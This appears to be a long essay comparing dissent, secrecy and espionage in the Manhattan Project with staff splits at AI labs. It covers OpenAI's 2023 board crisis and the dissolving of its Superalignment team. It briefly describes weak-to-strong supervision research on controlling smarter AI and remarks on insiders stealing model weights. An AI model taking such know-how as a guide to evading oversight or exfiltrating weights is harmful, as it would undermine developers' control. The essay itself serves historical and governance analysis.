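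Compartmentalisation could also be dangerous. Feynman visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where some staff couldn't take precautions because nobody had told them that storing too much of their product together could start a chain reaction. At Los Alamos, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly meeting where scientists could discuss the whole project. Groves disliked it because each person who attended could give away far more about the project.

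### The scientist who left

By the end of 1944, the Allies had learned that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, saw no further reason to stay and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

*Rotblat Account* describes why others who shared Rotblat's original motive stayed. Most often, they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most of his colleagues had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling other people's motives about 40 years later, but his account fits what happened. After Germany surrendered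 in May 1945, the work at Los Alamos went faster than ever. The scientists had lost the aim that brought them together, but finishing the bomb still united them.

Rotblat's departure was unlikely to change his colleagues' minds. When he asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone his reasons for leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In Hirschman's terms, he had exit without voice, so his colleagues never heard the argument that had persuaded him.

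In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, concludes from this that anyone who joins a race to build a dangerous technology should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. The Manhattan Project's scientists had no such agreement, so each had to decide alone whether Germany's failure was a reason to quit.

### Dissent in Chicago

Organised dissent began at the project's Chicago laboratory, whose scientists had finished most of their work on reactors and had more time to think about what would follow. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had fled Germany, chaired a committee of seven there. In a June 1945 report, the committee warned that an unannounced attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before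 representatives of the United Nations.

The Franck committee also expected other countries to need only three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years later. *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (Langosco, 2022) reports that American leaders had not believed the Soviets could do it so soon. On this point, the dissenters' forecast was more accurate than the one officials relied on.

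In July, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, had his colleague Farrington Daniels poll its scientists. Daniels asked which of five procedures came closest to their view of how "any new weapons that may develop should be used in the Japanese war", a question reprinted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists*. About 250 people worked under Daniels and 150 of them answered, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). Daniels (1945) reported the results in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

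| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon in the way most effective at bringing a prompt surrender at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
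| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Officials could read the results almost any way they liked. The first three procedures all allowed eventual military use, and together they got 87 per cent of the vote. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* calls this total a manipulation of the figures. But 83 per cent also chose some kind of demonstration before or instead of full use. The most popular answer was also the vaguest, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean exploding a bomb over an empty bay or over a naval base. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that officials often used the phrase as a euphemism for bombing a city. The secret ballot protected the scientists from pressure, but the question was so badly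 worded that much of this benefit was lost.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who in 1939 had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, tried to reach President Truman directly. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others at Chicago signed. The signers ranged from the director of the biology division to 20 people who were research assistants or had "junior" in their job titles.

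The petition gained less support elsewhere. At Oak Ridge, 18 scientists signed a version that asked for an explicit warning about the new weapon, while a smaller group wrote a counterpetition that accused Szilard of endangering security. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that military authorities then stopped the petition from circulating there. Edward Teller took it to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him not to circulate it, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. Compartmentalisation reduced support further, because people who didn't know about the bomb couldn't sign a petition about it.

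### Could the dissenters have changed the decision?

Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July, with the signatures in a sealed envelope for the president. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. That day the Army issued the order to drop the first bomb as soon as weather permitted after about 3 August. Groves kept the petition until 1 August, then sent it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Officials there decided that forwarding it would serve no useful purpose, and Truman never saw it. The first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

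The petition probably would have failed even without Groves's delay. Truman had inherited a project whose leaders already expected to use the bomb. In *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, Burr (2005) describes how historians disagree about how much he really decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one not to override existing plans. Truman wrote in his memoirs, quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, that he regarded the bomb as a military weapon. A petition would have had the best chance of success if Truman had still been undecided, but little in these accounts suggests that he was.

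Senior officials had also already heard the main arguments. The Franck Report reached Stimson's office in June, and his assistant summarised it for him. The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had a panel of four scientists: Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The panel replied that it could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, wanted to give Japan a warning, and Stimson and others wanted to let the Japanese keep their emperor. These men also failed to get their way, although they had far better access than the Chicago scientists.

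According to Kirstein, Compton's summaries told Washington that the Franck Report proposed outlawing any use of the bomb in war, and left out the conditions under which its signatories would have accepted an attack. Kirstein argues that this helped create a myth that the dissenters opposed any use of the bomb, when most objected only to using it without warning or surrender terms. If he is right, granting their demands would have changed less than people often suppose. The Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam on 26 July, and Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed them two days later. Truman could have read Szilard's petition, decided that he had largely met its conditions, and gone ahead. The petition's signatories could have answered that the terms were not detailed, since they did not mention the emperor or the bomb.

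Langosco summarises a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, who conclude from this history that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. Langosco accepts only a weaker claim, that would-be advisers need to understand the institutions they hope to influence. This seems right, since Szilard had no formal power in 1939 either, but he helped start the project by telling the government something it had reason to want to hear.

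The scientists' one power to halt the project was to stop working. This would have mattered most before July 1945, when the plutonium bomb's design still depended on a few specialists at Los Alamos. If 30 of them had left, as Rotblat did, the first test might have been delayed by months. But they were the least likely to leave, because they were the busiest and wanted most to see the bomb work. By the time Chicago's scientists signed the petition, Los Alamos had nearly finished, and their own work was no longer essential.

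The dissenters had more influence after the war, when many of them campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. Even then, officials cut parts of the Franck Report before allowing its publication in 1946. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) found that some of the cuts had no technical justification. In one deleted sentence, the scientists feared that an unannounced attack might lead other nations to see America as a new Germany.

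### Fuchs and Hall

While Groves worried about Szilard, two physicists at Los Alamos were giving the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, had been passing information since 1941. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate, was 19 when he approached Soviet agents in New York in the autumn of 1944. Neither man knew about the other, so Moscow could use each man's reports to check the other's.

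Neither spied because of a quarrel with his colleagues. Fuchs was quiet, hard-working and well liked, and he lent Feynman his car so that Feynman could visit his dying wife. He spied because he trusted Soviet policy. Hall said decades later that he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb might lead to. The physicist Niels Bohr had a similar fear, but instead of acting on his own as Hall did, he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the project and left the decision to them. They rejected the idea and agreed that he should be watched.

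This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 1,000 people at Los Alamos knew enough to help the Soviets, and each had a 0.2 per cent chance of deciding to do so. The chance that at least one would is about 86 per cent. A laboratory can be very united and still have this problem, because the loyalty of the other 998 doesn't restrain the two who disagree.

The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Its first bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Oppenheimer's open discussions probably helped Fuchs and Hall, but they also helped the laboratory solve the plutonium bomb's difficult design problems in time for the test in July 1945. Stricter compartmentalization would have protected the secret better but slowed the work. Hall's defenders say that a second nuclear power discouraged the United States from using the bomb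 again. That may be true, but Hall's spying also helped Stalin get the bomb, and at 19 Hall could not have known which effect would matter more.

Security staff looked for the wrong signs of disloyalty. They had a thick file on Rotblat, who wanted to go home, and kept Szilard under surveillance because he was argumentative. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* records that Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser that day, looking for evidence against Szilard. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it treats its loudest critics as its likeliest leakers, because someone who plans to copy a model's weights has good reason to seem agreeable.

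### Rival groups in Germany

The German uranium project was much less unified than the American one. Kurt Diebner, a physicist at the Army's weapons office, organised it in 1939 and later ran his own experiments at Gottow, near Berlin. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist left in Germany, led a separate group in Berlin and Leipzig. Heisenberg's circle had a low opinion of Diebner as a scientist. Both groups also wanted the limited supplies of uranium and of heavy water, which their type of reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction.

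The division between Heisenberg's and Diebner's groups probably slowed German reactor work. Diebner's group hung cubes of uranium in heavy water and got better results than Heisenberg's, which used flat plates. Heisenberg nevertheless stayed with plates for a long time. In the spring of 1945 his team tried 664 cubes in a cave at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, but could not sustain a chain reaction. Timothy Koeth and Miriam Hiebert argued in 2019 that Diebner's group had about 400 more cubes, and that pooling them would have brought the Germans much closer to a working reactor.

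Even with a working reactor in December 1942, the Americans needed another two and a half years, several huge factories and most of the project's $2 billion to produce their first weapons. Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), traces this low spending to a review by the German Army's weapons office in the winter of 1941–42. The review concluded that nuclear weapons could not affect the outcome of the war, which German leaders still expected to end fairly soon, and the Army gave up control of most of the research. In June 1942, Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and asked for only modest support. Walker argues that the two countries' research had been roughly comparable until then, and that the Americans pulled ahead because they moved to industrial production.

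Other historians blame Heisenberg or the regime. Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientists on the Allied mission that investigated the project, stressed Nazi interference in science and Heisenberg's complacency. Paul Lawrence Rose thought Heisenberg had badly misunderstood how much uranium a bomb would need. Thomas Powers argued that Heisenberg knew enough and quietly discouraged the project, but the evidence for this is largely what German physicists said after the war, when they had strong reason to present themselves as reluctant.

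Walker's explanation fits the order of events best. The worst competition for uranium and heavy water came after the Army had decided against an industrial effort, so it can't have caused that decision. The small budget may even have caused much of the rivalry. Groves could pay for several methods of enriching uranium at once, so their supporters had less need to fight over supplies. A united German group might have lobbied harder for money in 1942, but it would still have had to persuade leaders who wanted weapons within months.

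Germany's case also shows that whether division is harmful depends on what it delays. Heisenberg and Diebner kept their uranium cubes apart, which helped Germany's enemies by slowing the German nuclear project.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test in August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and others urged the American government to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the Manhattan Project's work, consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against an all-out effort, even though they thought it had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years.

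They disagreed about what to do instead. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States never build the hydrogen bomb. They feared it could become a weapon of genocide, and thought America's atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet attack. In a minority annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil in any light. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and pointed out that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. The majority wanted America to give up the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviets did, while Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend more on Soviet restraint.

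Truman received much better advice about the hydrogen bomb than he had about the atomic bomb in 1945. It came through an official channel from people who knew the physics, and they explained exactly where they disagreed. He still rejected it. In a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, three senior officials brought him their recommendation. He asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he approved the programme.

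Technical problems delayed the hydrogen bomb programme more than the scientific opposition that Teller later complained about. The decision took about three months, but calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design would not work, and he and Stanislaw Ulam did not find one that would until early 1951. Oppenheimer found the new idea so technically attractive that he stopped opposing its development. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on these weapons, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that America could have followed the committee's advice at little risk because it would still have had time to respond to a Soviet programme. His claim can't be tested, but he knew the weapons and the people, and had no obvious reason to flatter Oppenheimer.

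By then Teller had fallen out with the leaders of Los Alamos. He left and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, which the General Advisory Committee opposed because it would draw people away from the first. He won, and Livermore opened in California in September 1952 with York as its director. Los Alamos had already designed the first hydrogen bomb, which was tested two months later. Livermore's first tests, in 1953, failed, but the laboratory became successful later in the decade. It gave the government a second set of experts who could find faults in Los Alamos's designs, and also created a second group of people who wanted work on new weapons.

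Unlike an AI company founded by unhappy researchers, Livermore belonged to the government, as did Los Alamos. Neither laboratory could test or deploy a bomb without government approval, so Teller's split from Los Alamos added a competitor but didn't give anyone new the power to do either.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The letter of charges came from Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition eight years earlier and was now the Commission's general manager. Most of it concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives before the war, and his false statements to security officers about an approach made on behalf of the Soviets. But Nichols also charged that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and continued to oppose it after Truman decided to develop it.

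A three-man board heard the case against Oppenheimer in April and May 1954. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, protested that the charges could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions. Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, and said it was not punishing him for his advice.

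The Commission gave other reasons for its decision, so it is unclear how much Oppenheimer's advice contributed, but the decision could discourage other advisers either way. The Commission had asked for his judgement in 1949, and about four years later it presented that judgement to him as a reason for suspicion. A scientist considering an unpopular recommendation in 1955 could not rely on the distinction the Commission had drawn between Oppenheimer's opinions and his character. Nobody can count the recommendations that people softened or never wrote, and some scientists, including Rabi, continued to give frank advice.

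The hearing also divided the physicists for a generation, and many of Teller's former friends refused to speak to him. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in 2022 the American energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

The Chicago dissenters faced milder consequences. Officials listed the petition's signatories as "important" or "not important", but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signatories continued in weapons work after the war, either because they couldn't get clearance or because they no longer wanted to.

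### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In each of the American disputes, the government owned the weapons and a president could settle the argument. Private companies build most frontier AI, and no single official decides whether they may all go ahead. Their employees therefore have more freedom than Szilard had, since they can found a competitor or, within the limits of their contracts, speak to the press. But if an employee persuades one company to stop, the others can continue.

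The Manhattan Project's scientists were racing Germany, and in 1944 they could find out that Germany was losing. An AI company's competitors are unlikely to give up on a particular date, so its staff may never get such a clear reason to stop. War also made secrecy and obedience easier to justify, and many of the scientists had relatives fighting in the Pacific. AI researchers might not accept such tight secrecy to protect a product launch.

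Espionage would probably do more damage in AI than it did in the nuclear projects. Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviets a design, but the Soviets still needed four years to build reactors, produce plutonium and assemble a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished system and needs only suitable computers to run it.

Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in what experts can predict. Before the first test, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and others calculated that it could not. Saunders thinks that nuclear physics allowed estimates of risk that AI developers probably can't match, because they lack a comparable theory of how their systems work. Physicists still made serious mistakes. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in March 1954 wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.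 The bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But the designers could find the error afterwards and correct their calculations for the next test.

The Chicago scientists could therefore take the bomb's basic behaviour for granted and argue about politics and morality. Staff at a frontier AI lab have to argue about both, and they also disagree about what their system will do once they release it.

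## How did the splits at OpenAI from 2020 to 2024 affect its safety work?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that wanted AGI to benefit humanity. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Over the next five years, OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in two waves. Between those waves, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to reinstate him within five days. Much of the evidence from insiders comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018 and later started a competitor. Several witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and all were recalling events from years earlier.

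### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela, the vice president of safety and policy, left too, and in 2021 they and several colleagues founded Anthropic. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) counts seven former OpenAI leaders among the founders. The founders included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3, and Chris Olah, who led research into what happens inside neural networks.

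Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group left because of a disagreement about how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly. He said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own. He denied the common claim that they left because of Microsoft's money, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. Drew, a reporter at The Information, likewise attributes the departure to differences over how to run an AI company, given how fast the technology was advancing and what it might do. OpenAI announced the departure in friendly terms, saying that Amodei had always shared its goal of responsible AI and that his new project would probably focus more on research than on products.

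Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described something closer to a struggle for control. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025, records that he had once written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. But he admitted that he didn't know the conditions precisely, and his own notes listed him as one of Amodei's opponents. The two accounts can both be true, because someone who thinks a lab's leaders are careless has a good reason to ask for their jobs. It is hard for outsiders to distinguish that person from someone who just wants to be in charge.

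OpenAI lost a good deal of safety expertise in a few weeks. Paul Christiano, who led its work on aligning language models, also left in January 2021, separately from the Anthropic group. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. OpenAI then hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its alignment research. In 2022 his team helped produce InstructGPT, a set of models trained with human feedback to follow instructions. So OpenAI rebuilt much of the expertise it had lost, though it is impossible to know what the original group would have achieved there.

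Anthropic's effect on OpenAI is harder to judge. Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly, it said, to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' abilities, and OpenAI published a comparable framework in December. Anthropic may have pushed OpenAI to adopt more careful written policies, but OpenAI was already working on such risks, and the order of publication doesn't prove that one company influenced the other. Anthropic also became another company training frontier models, which added the dangers of more competition.

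### The case against Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive. The board owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat.

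Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, giving him the opportunity. The three independent directors who remained asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to them, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to stop the discussions.

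Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked her account with several of the colleagues it mentioned, and said it had not occurred to him to do so. He told the lawyers he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. If Murati had misunderstood an episode, everyone who read the memo would have made the same mistake.

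The directors did have their own concerns. McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and that the board doubted it could trust what he told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner spoke of a pattern of behaviour, with no single cause. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. She said her own complaints were entirely about management.

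Altman told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying". *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that when Musk's lawyer put the directors' accusations to Altman, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it.

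The earlier split also contributed to this one. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's caution favourably with OpenAI's conduct. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave the board. A month later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman as chief executive.

### Five days in November

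*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive.

The board announced Altman's firing on Friday 17 November 2023. It said publicly that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay at the company. He resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed him.

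On Saturday, OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. Sutskever recalled a meeting in which the executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but didn't think these qualified.

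That same weekend the directors discussed a merger that would have reversed the 2020 split and put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and remembered the other directors as much more favourable, Toner most of all. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other first. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles.

By Sunday 19 November, Altman was back in the office to negotiate. The board stood by its decision to remove him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. "Sam this is very bad," she wrote at about half past two. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and he was willing to hire all of OpenAI's staff.

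On Monday the employees sent the board a letter threatening to join that group unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. About 500 people had signed by morning and more than 700 by evening. Field puts the eventual total at more than 750. The company had about 770 employees, according to news reports, so roughly 97 per cent signed.

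Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman agreed to an investigation and didn't get his board seat back until March 2024.

### How the staff beat the board

The directors had the legal power to stop Altman from running OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work there. OpenAI would have carried on with some difficulty if 50 researchers had left, but if 750 had left, the directors would have controlled little more than a name and some contracts. Nadella said that week that Microsoft already had the rights to the technology, along with the people and the computing power to continue. The work would then have continued at Microsoft, a public company with no nonprofit board above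 it. Halting OpenAI would therefore not have stopped its work, and this became more obvious as more employees signed the letter threatening to leave.

The directors might have done better if they had explained why they dismissed Altman. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors told employees almost nothing about their evidence, while McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff about an "evil coup". Murati could have told her colleagues that her own complaints had helped cause the dismissal, but Toner said she showed no interest in doing so. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she could influence the outcome herself.

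The board's secrecy made a surprise possible, but it also took away the board's best chance of persuading anyone. If Murati and Sutskever had defended the decision to fire Altman to the staff in person on Friday afternoon, some researchers would probably have listened. That might not have been enough, because many employees liked Altman and nearly all had money at stake.

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, discussed the crisis a month later in Wiblin and Labenz's *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI, understanding OpenAI’s leadership drama* (2023). He thought the researchers had shown enormous influence over the company and now had a heavy responsibility to use it well. They had used it to restore a leader, but could in principle have made the same threat to stop a release.

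### What did the letter measure?

The signatories wrote that the board had undermined the company's mission. No doubt many of them meant it, but 97 per cent agreement on a letter is weak evidence that everyone signed for the same reason.

Money is an obvious alternative explanation for employees' support for Altman. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. Sutskever testified that he had not been concerned about losing his own stake, but he was a wealthy co-founder, and a junior engineer might have felt differently.

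Several people signed the letter because they feared the company would collapse. Sutskever said he was trying to save OpenAI from destruction. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there, testified that she signed because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft was even less likely to take safety seriously. She saw Altman's return as the lesser danger. Their testimony is useful because neither was a devoted supporter of Altman, but they gave it more than a year after leaving, when both had reason to distance themselves from the letter.

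This kind of fear can grow as more people sign. Suppose 300 of the 770 employees sign because they want Altman back. Another 300 have no strong view of him but don't want to stay in a half-empty building, so they sign once a third of their colleagues have. A further 150 would prefer a different chief executive, but sign when three-quarters of the company is about to leave. The letter then has 750 names, but only 300 of the signers wanted Altman for his own sake. The real proportions are unknown. The directors would have learned much more from a secret ballot with separate questions about Altman, the board and Microsoft, but they had no time to hold one.

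The letter shows that OpenAI's staff could act together very quickly, which looks like high cohesion. It doesn't show whether they were attached to the mission, to one another or to Altman, and these attachments would have very different effects if Altman ever wanted to release something dangerous.

### What the investigations settled

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They criticised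 the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

The trial in Musk's case produced much more testimony but no ruling on Altman's honesty. After 11 days of evidence and argument, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory and that the case concerned an alleged breach of charitable trust. The allegations of manipulation and a toxic culture remained largely unresolved, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reported.

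The crisis may have had something to do with safety, although WilmerHale's finding is often read as proof that it didn't. One of the board's complaints was that it couldn't rely on what Altman told it, and a board with the power to stop a dangerous release can't use that power well if it doesn't know what is happening. The directors may have been worried about future products without having a particular one in mind.

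### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Leike led it and gave themselves four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power, or compute, that it had secured by then.

Their first major paper, in December 2023, tested how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a rough analogy for humans who might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The team used a model at the level of GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, errors included. They also added a technique that encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident in its own answers when they differed from the labels. With this technique, GPT-4 typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was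 better than the weaker model but well below its own full ability.

On one reading, OpenAI's promise of compute was less generous than it sounded. If the company had secured 100 million chip-hours by July 2023, a fifth of that would be 20 million, or 5 million a year over four years. If it was using 200 million a year by 2025, it could have kept its promise by giving the team 2.5 per cent of that year's compute. Other readings of the promise would give the team far more.

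By most accounts the team got far less computing power than it was promised. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to the promised 20 per cent. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would confirm or refute this. Leike's public statement that his team had sometimes struggled for compute supports the general complaint, but he didn't give a number.

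Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on 14 May 2024. Sutskever was polite about the company, and later testified that he had a big new vision that better suited a new company. Leike wrote bluntly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved the team they had led and spread its work among other research groups, which it described as closer integration. Altman agreed with Leike that there was a lot more to do. He and Brockman then published a longer defence, saying that OpenAI had built the foundations for safe deployment and would need still more rigorous testing as its models improved.

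John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work. He left in August for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. In October the company closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. Campbell, a member of the team, testified that about half of her colleagues left instead of taking other jobs at OpenAI.

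The events of November contributed to some of these departures. Saunders, who worked on the Superalignment team, wrote that after the crisis he lost trust in both the old board's ability to govern and the good faith of OpenAI's leaders. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety. But Leike's dispute was about priorities and resources and might have ended the same way under any board.

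Some of these people changed OpenAI's policy before they left. When the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework in 2023, the first version didn't say whether OpenAI would release a system that it rated a "Critical" danger. A senior executive asked whether the staff couldn't imagine wanting to. Saunders and several others objected, arguing that OpenAI should release nothing rated "High" or "Critical" until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI made that commitment, and Saunders gives it credit for doing so, but he remained uneasy that the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. When he wrote about it in 2024, the commitment was still in place, but many or all of the people who had spoken up in that discussion had left, so the next draft would have fewer critics.

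### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Employees who left OpenAI had another reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he thought the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

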